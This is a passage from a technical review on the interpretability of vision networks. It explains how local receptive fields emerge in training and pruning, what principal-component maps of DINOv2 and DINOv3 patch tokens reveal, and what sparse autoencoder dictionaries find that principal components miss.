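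For Gaussian pixels with a variance of one, φ is linear, with φ(s) ≈ 0.80s. For pixels that are either −1 or 1, φ(0.4) ≈ 0.34 and φ(0.8) ≈ 0.82, so doubling s here multiplies φ by 2.4. If one region's weights are slightly larger than the rest, they then grow more than proportionally, and the other weights become relatively smaller. If φ rises less than proportionally, large weights lose their relative advantage, and the unit ends up with a wave or a flat pattern.

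An approximation of φ for small s relates this behaviour to the kurtosis of the pixel values. The unit should localise if their excess kurtosis is sufficiently negative, and should not if it is sufficiently positive. When it is near zero, the unit may or may not localise. Pixels that are −1 or 1 with equal probability have an excess kurtosis of −2, the lowest possible.

Lufkin and colleagues tested the condition on synthetic data with a range of kurtoses, using 30 random starting points for each. The inverse participation ratio was close to 1 when the excess kurtosis was negative and almost 0 when it was positive. On data made up of the values −1 and 1, integrating the equation gave the correct position of the unit's peak for 26 of 28 starting points. Networks with 10 hidden units localised at an excess kurtosis of −0.93 but learned waves at 3.28.

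Non-Gaussian data do not always produce localised weights. ICA did find local components in data with an excess kurtosis of 7.66, because it searches for any departure from a Gaussian, positive or negative. An explanation of ICA's local filters therefore does not necessarily apply to a trained network.

Localisation also fails for elliptical distributions. An image from such a distribution is a random direction, with all directions equally likely, multiplied by a random length and then stretched to give the desired covariance. The weights affect only the scale of the distribution of the unit's weighted sum, so the training error can depend on them only through the variance of this sum in each class. Lufkin and colleagues prove, under a mild condition on the two covariance matrices, that the weights end up as sinusoids. They confirmed this on three elliptical distributions, including one for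 which the weighted sum has infinite kurtosis. On another, the weights became nearly constant, which is a sinusoid of frequency zero.

The contrast model of Eichhorn and colleagues is elliptical, and it gave natural image patches a shorter code than ICA did. Much of what makes small photographic patches non-Gaussian may therefore not be enough by itself to localise the unit that Lufkin and colleagues analyse.

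### Pruning a network trained on photographs

Experiments on synthetic images don't show whether ordinary photographs have the same effect. Ingrosso and Goldt note that fully connected networks trained to classify photographs do not develop convolution-like weights without extra help. In *Sifting out the features by pruning*, Pellegrini and Biroli (2021) provided this help through iterative magnitude pruning, which repeatedly removes small weights. They used nearly 1.3 million ImageNet photographs, reduced to 32 by 32 pixels, and a network with three hidden layers of 1,024 units each.

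1. Train the network for 100,000 steps.
2. In each hidden layer, remove the 30% of the remaining weights that are closest to zero.
3. Reset the surviving weights to the values they had after the first 1,000 steps.
4. Train again and repeat.

After 13 rounds of pruning, about 1% of the weights remained, which left an average first-layer unit with 31 of its 3,072 inputs. Accuracy on the 1,000 classes rose from under 9% to over 12%, which is low but well above the 0.1% expected from random guessing. Each unit's remaining connections were mostly close together in the image. Many of the best-connected units had stripes of positive and negative weights, like edge detectors, and removing these units reduced accuracy most.

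The pruning rule depends only on a weight's size, not its position, so the locality comes from training. Locality also depends on the task. Pellegrini and Biroli sorted the 1,000 classes into 10 groups, either by meaning, such as dogs or birds, or by an arbitrary rule. Accuracy reached 36% for the meaningful groups and 13% for the arbitrary ones. The photographs were the same, but only the meaningful groups led to local connections. Locality also disappeared when the training set was very small. The network must therefore learn something from the images that helps with new ones, because the statistics of the images are not enough to produce locality.

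Redman, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *How Iterative Magnitude Pruning Discovers Local Receptive Fields*, repeated the procedure with two hidden layers. As a control, they also ran it on Gaussian images with the same means and covariances as the photographs, estimated separately for each class and colour channel. After ten rounds of pruning, the remaining connections were local in the networks trained on photographs but had no obvious structure in those trained on Gaussian images.

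This agrees with the synthetic experiment, but the control is weaker. Redman and colleagues estimated the Gaussian images from only about 100 photographs per class, a limitation they acknowledge. They also used these images to study the networks' connections, not their accuracy. As the arbitrary groups show, pruning leaves no local connections when a network learns its task badly, so poor learning could account for part of the difference. By contrast, accuracy in Ingrosso and Goldt's control was almost the same on both kinds of image.

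Pruning over several rounds gave cleaner and more local connections than removing the same share of weights in one step, and removing weights at random gave no local connections. Redman and colleagues suggest that each round makes the units' weighted sums less Gaussian, which helps the next round to localise the weights. To test this, they computed how the kurtosis of a unit's weighted sum would change if one weight were removed. On average, pruning removed weights in the round when their removal first made the sum less Gaussian. This is a correlation between the order of pruning and the kurtosis. Proving that pruning makes the best possible choice would require comparing all possible sets of weights, which is infeasible.

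The weighted sums in this network had a positive excess kurtosis (a kurtosis above 3). Redman and colleagues contrast this with Lufkin and colleagues' finding that localisation requires negative excess kurtosis. However, that requirement applies to the values of single pixels, and Redman and colleagues measured sums over many pixels. The two results are compatible unless the pixel values of the photographs also turn out to have a clearly positive excess kurtosis.

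### Locality that the designer builds in

A convolutional network computes each first-layer value from a small window of the image, using the same weights at every position. Weights outside the window are zero by design. Lufkin and colleagues cite the first-layer filters of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, as an example of localisation without a sparsity penalty. But AlexNet's design limits these filters to 11 by 11 pixels, so their small size is little evidence about photographs. The edges and colour contrasts inside the window are better evidence, because training could have produced other patterns.

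Widening a convolutional filter's window can separate locality imposed by the window from locality learned in training. Ingrosso and Goldt trained convolutional networks on one-dimensional inputs of 100 pixels, with windows between 9 and 59 pixels wide. The filters had much the same shape at every width and resembled the localised units of the fully connected network. In the wider windows, training had set most of the weights close to zero, although the architecture allowed them to be large.

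Vision transformers also have some built-in locality, since their first layer processes each patch separately. Their later layers can combine information from any two patches, so local behaviour in those layers needs another explanation.

The same question has come up for diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (2024) assumes that each output pixel depends only on a neighbourhood of the input and that shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount. The paper treats both assumptions as biases of the architecture and uses them to accurately predict individual images from convolutional models. *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* (Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence that the locality of deep diffusion models comes from the image data.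 The accurate predictions are consistent with both explanations, because a network that learned locality from data would produce the same images as one whose architecture imposed it.

### From the first layer to deep layers

Pellegrini and Biroli pruned all but 0.3% of a network's weights, then traced the remaining connections back to the pixels to find which part of the image each unit drew on. First-layer units were local and second-layer units were partly local, but even in this very sparse network, third-layer units drew on most of the image.

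Built-in locality also weakens with depth. After two layers of 3 by 3 filters, each unit depends on a region of 5 by 5 pixels, and after three, 7 by 7. Layers that reduce the resolution widen this region much faster. A deep unit may still respond to something small, such as an ear, but the layout of its connections does not show whether it does.

The theory of localisation does not yet cover deeper layers. Ingrosso and Goldt leave the effect of depth to future work. Lufkin and colleagues' equation describes a single unit early in training, and does not account for the preferred orientation of edge detectors even in the first layer. Redman and colleagues found that pruning also raised the kurtosis of the weighted sums in their second layer, which suggests that higher-order structure still matters there. But kurtosis describes how the sums are distributed over images, and a unit can have a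 peaked distribution without being tied to a small part of the frame.

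## What do principal components of deep activations show?

The patch tokens of a vision transformer keep their places on the image grid, so researchers can run PCA on them and colour each patch by its coefficients. These maps show where in a picture each component is strong, whereas a deep unit's connections do not reveal which part of a picture it responds to. In maps of the DINO networks, objects and their parts often appear in different colours, even though the networks were trained without object labels.

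### From patch tokens to a colour map

The DINOv2 network described earlier produces 256 patch tokens for one image, each with 768 numbers. Turning them into a colour map takes five steps.

1. Stack the patch tokens as the rows of a table, leaving out the cls and register tokens.
2. Run PCA on the table and keep the first three components, each a direction with 768 weights.
3. Project every token onto these directions, which gives each patch three coefficients.
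4. Rescale the coefficients of each component so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1.
5. Use a patch's three rescaled coefficients as its amounts of red, green and blue.

Suppose the coefficients range from −6 to 4 on the first component, from −2 to 8 on the second and from −4 to 6 on the third. A patch with coefficients (4, −2, 1) gets full red, no green and half blue, which makes a pinkish red. This map colour is unrelated to the patch's colour in the photograph. Two patches with the same map colour have the same values along three directions but may differ in the other 765.

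PCA doesn't use the positions of the patches. Shuffling the rows of the table would leave the covariance matrix and the components unchanged, so if neighbouring patches have similar colours, their activations were already similar. An object stands out because its patches have similar coefficients, even though the components are dense and so also active on the rest of the image.

The sign of each component and the assignment of components to colours are arbitrary. There are 8 ways to choose the three signs and 6 ways to assign the three colours, so the same data can produce 48 maps. In *DINOv3*, the report on DINOv2's successor, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) say they tried all the combinations and show the one they found most visually compelling. The differences between patches have the same size in all 48 maps, so this choice cannot create a boundary or remove noise. It can change which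 regions stand out, for instance because people see differences in green more easily than in blue.

Siméoni and colleagues compared four networks in this way and judged DINOv3's maps to be sharper and less noisy than the others. A test without PCA gives better evidence for the ranking than the maps do. They trained a linear classifier on the activations to label the regions of scenes in the ADE20k dataset. The average overlap between predicted and true regions, out of 100, was 55.9 for DINOv3, 49.5 for DINOv2, and 49.3 and 42.7 for the other two networks.

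### One image, one class or a whole dataset

The table can hold the tokens of one image or of many. If it pools many images, its variance is the sum of the variance between patches of the same image and the variance between the images' averages. PCA on one image captures only the first of these. If every patch of a daytime photograph has the value 1 along some direction and every patch of a night-time photograph has −1, the variance along this direction is 0 within each photograph and 1 in a table that pools them.

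Principal components fitted to a single image show how the network divides up that image. Siméoni and colleagues display three components as colours for a high-resolution aerial photograph, and these separate roads, houses and greenery. The colours cannot be compared between images fitted separately, since a dog's ear might be red in one and green in another.

*DINOv2* (2023) fits PCA to the patches of several related images together, and the same colours then fall on corresponding parts in each image. *Evaluating General Purpose Vision Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2023) reports the same for X-ray, CT and MRI scans, but describes the task as easier because medical images vary less between examinations. *DINOv2* also matches patches between pairs of images by the distance between their full activations. Parts still matched when the pose changed, and between photographs and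 drawings, so the correspondence does not depend on PCA.

Principal components fitted to a whole dataset are the directions along which activations vary most across all kinds of images. In *DINO-Tok*, Jia, Li and colleagues (2025) computed such components from a large part of ImageNet for a DINO network with 768 units, then reconstructed photographs from a quarter of them at a time. The 192 components with the most variance preserved objects and their structure better than the first 192 units did, while the 192 with the least variance gave only blurry noise. The leading components therefore carry most of the information about a picture's layout, but a reconstruction test can easily miss information that matters for only a few images.

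### Foreground, background and parts

In pooled fits on DINOv2, the first component often separates the main object from its background. The DINOv2 paper keeps only the patches with a positive coefficient, which traces the object's boundary well in its examples. *A generalizable 3D framework and model for self-supervised learning in medical imaging* (2025) finds that the first component typically makes the same split in a network for medical volumes. It thresholds that component to mask the background and shows the next three as colours.

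The variance between objects and background can explain why the first component tends to separate them. Suppose a share p of the patches belongs to objects, and the average object token lies at a distance d from the average background token. This difference alone contributes a variance of p(1 − p)d² along the line between the two averages. The contribution is 0.25d² if objects cover half of the patches, but 0.0475d² if they cover 5%. Small objects are therefore less likely to determine the first component.

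Since the sign is arbitrary, the object may have the negative coefficients. *Neural Semantic Surface Maps* (2023) therefore chooses the side that agrees with the network's attention, a map of the patches that the last layer uses most. The threshold is also a choice. Wagner and Harmeling (2025), in *Object-Aware DINO (Oh-A-Dino)*, pool 50 images and set the threshold at the median, so their first mask always keeps half of the pooled patches, however much of the images the objects cover. They then set the background patches to zero and run PCA again, because the first mask sometimes cuts through objects.

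Another reason parts become visible is that the background is removed before PCA is fitted again. The difference between object and background then no longer uses up a component, and the largest remaining differences are within the object, such as between head and legs. Siméoni and colleagues likewise mask the background in some of their maps to focus PCA on the subject.

The split has limits as an object detector. Siméoni and colleagues tested several networks with TokenCut, a method that finds objects from the similarities between patches, and report that DINOv2 fails at this task, partly because of artefacts in its activations. A component with large variance is also not necessarily useful. *JEPA-Bisim* (2026) uses vision networks to plan movements through a simulated maze. In that setting, the first component of DINOv2 and two related networks mostly reflects backgrounds and objects that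 are irrelevant to the task. The paper cautions that this may not hold for every network or environment.

### Do the maps merely show position?

A vision transformer must be given the position of each patch, because its attention layers would otherwise treat the patches as an unordered set. DINOv2 does this by adding a learned position vector to each token at the input. Neighbouring patches might therefore have similar colours only because they are close together.

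To test this, Fel, Wang and colleagues trained linear decoders to identify a patch's position on the 16 by 16 grid from its token at each layer of DINOv2. The decoders were almost perfect in the early layers, but their accuracy fell sharply after layer 8. Each decoder has one weight vector per position, and these 256 vectors span many dimensions in the early layers but only a plane in the last ones. The change is like replacing a separate label for every square with a horizontal and a vertical coordinate.

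In PCA fits on single images, position appeared around the third to fifth components, so it does not account for the two leading ones. But if position lies partly in the third component, it can affect one of the three colours in a map. When Fel, Wang and colleagues removed the positional directions, the maps still changed smoothly between neighbouring patches, so position is not the only source of smoothness. However, they removed only the positional information that a linear decoder can use, and position could remain in a non-linear form. PCA can also turn smooth variation into wave-like patterns of its own, so a smooth map does not show what causes the smoothness.

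In photographs, content is linked to position, because skies usually lie at the top and subjects near the centre. Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues (2026), in *What DINO Saw*, therefore used 100 microscope images of materials, each of which looks much the same throughout. They trained linear models on about 2.5% of the patches to predict values that rise steadily across the image, such as from left to right. On the remaining patches, predictions from DINOv2's output explained at least 80% of the variance in these ramps. A few individual units were almost pure ramps, whatever the image showed.

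This is compatible with the collapse of decoding in late layers because the two tests require different precision. Naming the exact square is much harder than estimating how far to the left a patch lies. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) measured about 20% accuracy for exact positions in the last layers of DINOv2, far above the 0.4% expected from guessing among 256 squares, so late tokens retain a rough position.

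Pawlowsky and colleagues found the same bias in DINOv3 and in a network trained to fill in masked parts of images, but much less of it in networks that learned from labels or captions. In DINOv2, position is spread over many units in the early layers and then declines, whereas in DINOv3 the units become more positional with depth. DINOv3 applies its positional information at every attention layer, using the relative positions of patches. *AutoRASOR* (2026) compared DINOv3's patch activations on 45 microscope images and also found that position had a stronger effect in later layers.

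*INSID3* (2026) also finds a strong tendency in DINOv3 for a patch to resemble patches at the same place in other images. The tendency is much weaker in DINOv2. This is compatible with accurate ramp predictions from DINOv2, because a linear model can predict a property that contributes little to the size of an activation, whereas the similarity between two activations depends mainly on the properties that contribute most. PCA is closer to the similarity measure, since it ranks directions by variance.

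INSID3 removes position with the help of an image of random noise. Such an image has the same statistics everywhere, so systematic differences between its patches must come from their positions. As *DINO-KNN* (2026) describes the procedure, the noise image's tokens form a table F₀. A singular value decomposition, which is the calculation behind PCA but here without centring, gives the leading directions of F₀ as the columns of a matrix B. Every table of tokens F then becomes

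F(I − BBᵀ)

where I is the identity matrix, and each row is rescaled to length one. After this step, the similarities caused by position faded while those on the object remained stable, and DINOv3 matched corresponding points of different objects more accurately. Without centring, however, the first direction may partly be the average activation. The projection would then remove something that all patches share as well as position.

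Bi-orthogonal factor decomposition separates position from content by averaging. At each layer, it writes the token of patch p in image x as

token = μ + μₚ + c(p, x)

Here μ is the average over all images and patches, μₚ is the average at position p minus μ, and c(p, x) is the remainder, called content. Using 5,000 ImageNet photographs, the paper found that linear decoders could identify positions from the content no better than chance. This result is almost guaranteed, because a linear decoder relies on differences between the averages at different positions, and the method removes those differences. The content could still contain non-linear traces of position. The position term μₚ also includes whatever photographers tend to put at that position, such as sky at the top.

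DINOv2 kept a two-dimensional layout of positions through its intermediate layers, while in a network trained on labels the layout was nearly one-dimensional by the middle layers. The difference in training is a plausible cause, since both networks had the same number of layers, but their patch sizes also differed.

Representing content also seems to require little information about position. Pawlowsky and colleagues replaced DINOv2's positional vectors with a rule that depends only on the distance between patches, then trained the network to reproduce its original activations. The new activations were more uniform across the microscope images, and performance on standard tests of region labelling stayed about the same or improved.

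### How many dimensions do activations occupy?

A map shows three components, but a network may use many more. In *Exploring Learned Representations of Neural Networks with Principal Component Analysis*, Harley, Stinis and colleagues (2023) measured how many are needed to tell the classes apart. They used a ResNet-18, a convolutional network with eight blocks of layers. It correctly classified 92.5% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. After each block, they kept only the first principal components of the activations and trained three simple classifiers on them.

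- The 10-nearest-neighbour classifier assigns the most common class among the ten closest training images. About 100 components gave its best accuracy at any depth, and in the early blocks more components made it worse.
- The class-centre classifier picks the class with the nearest average. It also needed no more than about 100 components.
- The support vector machine, which here separates classes by flat boundaries, kept improving as components were added in the early blocks.

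In the last three blocks, two or three components were enough for all three classifiers to reach 90% of their best accuracy. In the second half of the network, the components needed to reach that level carried only 20% to 40% of the variance. The usual rule of keeping enough components for 90% of the variance would therefore keep many more than classification requires. But the support vector machine's gains in early blocks show that low-variance components can contain information about the classes.

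The small numbers in late blocks partly reflect the task. Towards the end of a well-trained classifier, the activations of each class gather near the class average, a phenomenon called neural collapse. With ten classes, these averages span at most nine dimensions after centring, so a few components can separate them. The limit rises to 999 for a network that distinguishes 1,000 classes, and it does not apply to DINOv2, which was trained without class labels.

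The number of principal components can also greatly exceed the number of ways in which the data vary. Harley and colleagues recount earlier measurements in which the number of components needed to explain 90% of the variance was ten to a hundred times larger than non-linear estimates of dimension. The moving bump on the ring of pixels similarly varies only in position but takes six waves to reconstruct. In the earlier measurements, the number of components also followed a similar pattern across layers in trained and untrained networks, so counting components by variance may be of little use for studying the effects of training.

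Within a single image, a few components explain most of the variance between DINOv2's patch tokens. Fel, Wang and colleagues propose that each token is a mixture of a few landmark activations, such as typical points for an animal or a depth. They reconstructed the tokens from ten landmarks per image about as well as with their sparse autoencoder. Mixtures of ten points span at most nine dimensions. They describe these results as compatible with their proposal but not proof of it, since other mechanisms could produce the same results.

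### Comparing layers and networks

Two networks can represent the same information with different units. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method for comparing networks that allows for this. It treats each unit as the list of its values over a set of images, then proceeds in two steps.

1. For each layer, keep enough of the leading directions to explain 99% of the variance.
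2. Find the combination of directions from one layer and the combination from the other whose values correlate most strongly. Repeat this with new directions that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and average the correlations.

The second step is canonical correlation analysis. Applying an invertible linear transformation, such as a rotation, to one layer's activations does not change the result.

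Raghu and colleagues applied the method to two convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starting points. In a layer with 512 units, keeping only the first 25 shared directions gave almost the same accuracy as keeping all 512. Keeping the same number of individual units, chosen at random or for high activation, gave much lower accuracy. Even 100 well-chosen units gave lower accuracy than the first 20 directions, so those directions must on average draw on at least five units each.

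They also compared each layer during training with its final state. Layers near the input generally settled first, apart from the very top layers. Freezing the lower layers one after another during training saved computation and improved accuracy on new images. In an ImageNet network, sensitivity to fire engines emerged in earlier layers than sensitivity to particular dog breeds, and similar breeds had similar sensitivity profiles across layers.

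Such comparisons show that layers share a subspace, but not that their individual components match. The average also gives each correlation the same weight, however much of the variance its direction carries. Jiang, Baek and Kolter (2023) later compared the components themselves in *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features*. They trained 20 ResNet-18 networks on different random parts of CIFAR-10 and took 50 components from the last hidden layer of each. When they grouped components whose values on the test images correlated strongly, the 1,000 components formed 680 groups. Many components therefore had few or no counterparts in other networks, although the number of groups depends on the correlation threshold.

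### Features without enough variance

PCA ranks a feature by its variance, which depends on both how often the feature occurs and how strongly the network represents it. Suppose a feature adds 1 to the activation along its own direction when present and 0 when absent. If it occurs in a fraction p of the inputs, its variance is p(1 − p).

| Share of inputs with the feature | Variance | Strength needed to match a feature present in half of the inputs |
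|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | No strength is enough |
| 50% | 0.25 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 1.7 |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 5 |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 16 |

Subtracting the mean removes a feature present in every input. A rare feature remains in the data, but usually appears in components that explain little variance. Many rare features may have similar variances, which gives PCA little basis for separating them, so a single component can mix several. PCA also cannot return more components than there are units.

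The grouping by Jiang and colleagues suggests that there are many rare features. A few groups occurred in many images, but most occurred in few. Images that the networks classified with low confidence tended to contain more of the rare groups. Jiang and colleagues kept only the first 50 components of each network, so they probably missed even rarer features.

A map can also lack a distinction because the network barely represents it. Wagner and Harmeling found that searches with DINO features retrieved objects of the right shape and size, but often of the wrong colour or material. Jia and colleagues found colour shifts and missing textures when they reconstructed photographs from all the units of the final layer. Adding more components would not restore these details, but using activations from earlier layers did improve the reconstructions.

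Changing the sample can recover some of the missing features. The dog's head from the earlier example is constant in a table with one row per image, but it varies in a table of patches because it covers only some of them. Adding photographs without dogs makes it vary in the first table too. A rabbit that appears in one photograph out of 10,000 contributes almost nothing to a fit on the whole dataset. In a fit on that photograph alone, it might cover 30% of the patches, which gives it a variance of 0.21 and a good chance of appearing among the first components.

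## What do sparse features show that principal components miss?

Sparse methods can separate features that occur in few images, and features that share the same units, by using the fact that most features are absent from most inputs. PCA does not use this fact, and it tends to blend these features because it ranks directions by variance and returns no more components than there are units.

### Three features in a plane

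Suppose a layer has two units but the network needs three features, such as fur, feathers and scales. It can place them at 120 degrees to one another:

v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), v₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Each image has exactly one of the three features, with strength 1, and all three are equally common. The mean activation is then (0, 0). The first unit has a variance of (1 + 0.25 + 0.25)/3 = 0.5, the second has (0 + 0.75 + 0.75)/3 = 0.5, and their covariance is 0. The variance is therefore 0.5 along every direction in the plane, so any two perpendicular directions are equally valid principal components, and no such pair contains all three features.

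A code with one active atom and non-negative coefficients recovers all three, because the atoms v₁, v₂ and v₃ reconstruct every activation exactly and no other three atoms do. If the strengths vary, the activations lie along three rays from the origin, and the same atoms still reconstruct them.

Superposition means storing more features than there are units, along directions that are not orthogonal. The features then interfere with one another. An image with only the first feature has a value of −0.5 along v₂ and v₃, although those features are absent. A ReLU removes these negative values, but it does not correct the interference when features occur together. The sum v₁ + v₂ has a value of only 0.5 along each of v₁ and v₂, and all three features together cancel to zero. Among images with at least one feature, 57% have two or more if each feature is independently present in half of all images,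 compared with about 1% if each is present in 1% of them.

Superposition therefore suits sparse features, and small networks use it to represent them. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) trained small ReLU networks on synthetic data with sparse features and found that the networks represented more features than they had dimensions. Some features formed triangles like the one above, in which each feature takes up two thirds of a dimension, and others formed opposite pairs, pentagons or tetrahedra. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, the arrangement changes with the training objective and the data, and correlated features can form clusters or cycles instead. Features in real image networks may not form such regular shapes.

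Activations in image networks seem to add up roughly as superposition requires. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) compared a vision transformer's activations for photographs of a dog, a cat and the two together. The sum of the dog and cat activations resembled the activation for both animals together. Over ten further examples, the resemblance was significantly above a baseline for activations but not for pixels. This supports the assumption that features add, but it does not show that there are more features than units.

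### How a sparse autoencoder finds the atoms

An SAE has to learn its atoms from activations alone. In the basic form that Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, describe, the encoder turns an activation a into a code z, and the decoder turns the code back into an approximation â:

z = ReLU(W_enc a + b_enc)

â = W_dec z + b_dec

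The columns of W_dec are the atoms. Training adjusts both matrices and both offsets to minimise the reconstruction error plus the sparsity penalty:

‖a − â‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|

In the three-feature example, the rows of W_enc can be v₁, v₂ and v₃, with offsets of zero. For the activation (2, 0), the dot products with these rows are 2, −1 and −1. The ReLU sets the negative values to zero, which gives the code (2, 0, 0), and the decoder returns (2, 0).

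The penalty also distorts the code, because it grows with the size of each coefficient. With one active atom and a true strength of 2, the loss is (2 − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = 2 − λ/2. A λ of 0.4 shrinks the coefficient to 1.8. A top-k SAE avoids this shrinkage by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest coefficients.

Even a top-k encoder can make mistakes that a slower search would avoid. For v₁ + v₂, the encoder above computes 0.5 for each feature, so the reconstruction has half the correct length. Sparse coding without a large penalty would search for the coefficients and find 1 and 1. The error is smaller when atoms are nearly orthogonal, as random directions in a layer of 768 units are. The cosine between two such directions typically has a magnitude of about 0.04, compared with 0.5 in the triangle.

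### A dictionary for DINOv2

The dictionary that Fel, Wang and colleagues trained on DINOv2 has about 42 atoms for every unit. With 8 active atoms per token, it explains more than 88% of the variance in the activations. Each atom must be a weighted average of real activations, a constraint meant to make separate training runs agree.

Whether 88% explained variance is enough depends on the task. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) gradually coarsened DINOv3's activations and measured the effect on three tasks. Performance at classification and labelling image regions barely dropped until explained variance fell to about 80%, but depth estimation needed about 90% to keep 95% of its accuracy. These thresholds may not apply exactly here, because the network is different and an SAE's errors differ from those caused by coarsening.

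Fel, Wang and colleagues identified the atoms that matter for a task by using a linear model trained on the activations for that task. The model's output is a weighted sum of the activation's numbers, so it splits into one contribution per atom. An atom's importance is its average coefficient multiplied by how well its direction aligns with the model's weights. Classification used more of the dictionary than region labelling or depth estimation did. This probably reflects the tasks as much as the network, since a classifier with 1,000 outputs can use more directions than a model with a few.

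The 50 most important atoms for region labelling all fire along object boundaries. Some follow animal ears, others the edges of towers or the spines of sea urchins. The atoms lie close together in activation space and span relatively few dimensions. They mark an object's outline directly, whereas a principal component that separates the object from its background shows the outline only as the place where the component's values change.

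**Depth.** DINOv2 never received depth measurements, yet a linear model can estimate depth from its activations. Fel, Wang and colleagues altered images in five ways and recorded how the 100 most relevant atoms responded. They identified three families:

- Perspective atoms respond to converging lines. Warping the image and filtering out its coarse structure affected them most.
- Shadow atoms respond to cast shadows and gradual changes in light. They were most sensitive to a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood.
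- Texture atoms respond to abrupt changes between detailed and smooth areas. Blurring affected them, as did the median filter.

Many atoms responded to several alterations, so the families overlap. The alterations are also imprecise. For example, a median filter removes fine texture as well as soft shadows. The names of the families are partly based on inspecting images.

### Features that fire away from the object

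For several ImageNet classes, including rabbit, fox and cat, one of the three most important atoms is an "Elsewhere" atom, which fires around an object only when the object is present.

The atom fires on grass or sky, but its activation depends on the animal, so a map of where it fires would be a misleading guide to what the classifier relies on. Fel, Wang and colleagues tested this by hiding random parts of each picture, running the network 8,000 times for each explanation. For every position, they averaged the atom's activation over the runs in which that position was visible. The positions with the highest averages were on the animal.

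This is possible because attention moves information between tokens. It is also useful for classification. The classifier receives the average of all patch tokens together with the cls token, so evidence for a rabbit counts just as much in a background token as in one on the rabbit. Fel, Wang and colleagues interpret the atoms as a learned negation, roughly "there is a rabbit, but not here". A simpler explanation is that attention copies evidence of the rabbit into the background tokens, where it takes a different form from the evidence on the rabbit. The masking test is consistent with both explanations.

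PCA on the whole dataset would probably not isolate such a feature, because rabbits are too rare for the feature to have much variance. PCA on a single rabbit photograph could separate the rabbit from its surroundings, but it could not show that the background tokens differ from those in pictures without a rabbit.

### Global features in a sparse dictionary

An SAE limits how many atoms are active on a token but not the area an atom describes, so the DINOv2 dictionary contains global features too. Besides lighting and motion blur, the register-only atoms respond to wide-angle distortion, artistic style and the bright patterns light makes through water or glass. Since registers belong to no patch, a map of patches omits these atoms. One other atom fires in every image, but only on the cls token, and seems to do little more than identify that token.

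The three position atoms, which fire across the entire dataset, have low coefficients. Most other atoms fire much less often, and the rarest tend to have the highest coefficients. An atom that fires everywhere can be one of the eight because leaving it out would add a small error to very many tokens.

Sparse dictionaries for other transformers also contain position features. For *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on every layer of three networks and annotated 200 features per layer by hand. In a transformer trained on class labels, position features in early layers fire on particular rows, columns or patches, while those in later layers respond to broader areas, and together they cover the whole grid.

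Their early features for image content depend on the grid as well. One detects L-shaped corners, but only when the corner fits inside a single patch. A feature in a later layer fires on the foreheads of many kinds of animal. An early feature can therefore be spatially localised because of how the network divides the image into patches, while the later one follows a part of an object.

### From whales to landing gear

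The atoms described so far mostly concern patches. Olson and colleagues trained SAEs on DINOv2's cls token, which gives one activation per image, and looked for features that match groups in WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings. ImageNet's 1,000 classes come from this hierarchy, which places orcas and grey whales together under whales.

Each feature has a coverage score, based on the smallest WordNet group that contains every class that activates it. Coverage is the share of classes in that group that activate the feature. A feature activated only by the two whale classes has a coverage of 2/2, or 100%. If trombones also activate it, the smallest group contains hundreds of classes, and coverage falls to 1% or less.

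| Directions tested, over all 40 layers | Total | Coverage above 0.99 | Coverage above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original units | 61,440 | 0 | 0 |
| Random vectors | 491,520 | 6 | 6 |
| SAE features | 491,520 | 479 | 593 |

The SAE features clearly score above chance on coverage, but only about one in 1,000 exceeds 0.99. One stray class can greatly lower the score, so other features may match a group fairly well and still miss that threshold. Coverage can also be too lenient, because a feature for a single class always scores 1. Excluding these, layer 36 had 90 features with a coverage of 1, including ones for whales, sharks and rays, woodwind instruments, and warships.

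Olson and colleagues did not include principal components in this comparison. With one activation per image, the two whale classes make up about 0.2% of the data, so PCA on the whole dataset would be unlikely to give them their own component. It might well capture a broad division, such as that between animals and artefacts.

A specialised classifier has features at a finer scale. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a convolutional network that distinguishes 70 families of aircraft with 92.2% accuracy. An SAE with 8,192 atoms explained 99.8% of the variance in the network's last layer before averaging. Some atoms fire mainly on landing gear, on the struts between a biplane's wings or on the fairings under a wing. One atom fires on the fuselage windows of business jets and another on those of airliners.

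The atoms often don't match aircraft parts exactly. One landing-gear atom fires only on Boeing 737s and sometimes responds to the engine, so it may represent a combination of part and aircraft type. The layer has only 7 by 7 positions, which makes it hard to tell a wheel from the engine beside it. Sharma chose the eight atoms studied in detail partly because they were easy to interpret, so we can't infer from them how many of the 8,192 atoms are easy to interpret.

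### Opposite and clustered atoms

In the simplest account of superposition, a network has many features along nearly orthogonal directions, and each input activates only a few. If so, a good dictionary should have nearly orthogonal atoms. Fel, Wang and colleagues compared the DINOv2 atoms with random vectors and with vectors spread as evenly as possible. Training made the initially random atoms less evenly spread. Most pairs remained weakly related, but some atoms formed tight clusters and others pointed in almost exactly opposite directions.

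The two atoms in an opposite pair often have opposite meanings, such as white and black shirts, or vertical and horizontal lines. An SAE needs two atoms for such a contrast because its coefficients cannot be negative, whereas a single principal component can represent both ends with positive and negative coefficients. Counting each atom as a separate feature therefore overstates the number of independent properties. But opposite pairs do not rule out superposition, since the toy networks produced them as well. The related meanings of the two atoms are the evidence against the simplest account.

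Clusters are more direct evidence against near-orthogonality. They may form because features that often occur together end up with similar directions. However, the correlation between how often two atoms fire together and how similar their directions are was only 0.28. Even this correlation may mean little because, as Fel, Wang and colleagues point out, linear reconstruction makes it positive anyway.

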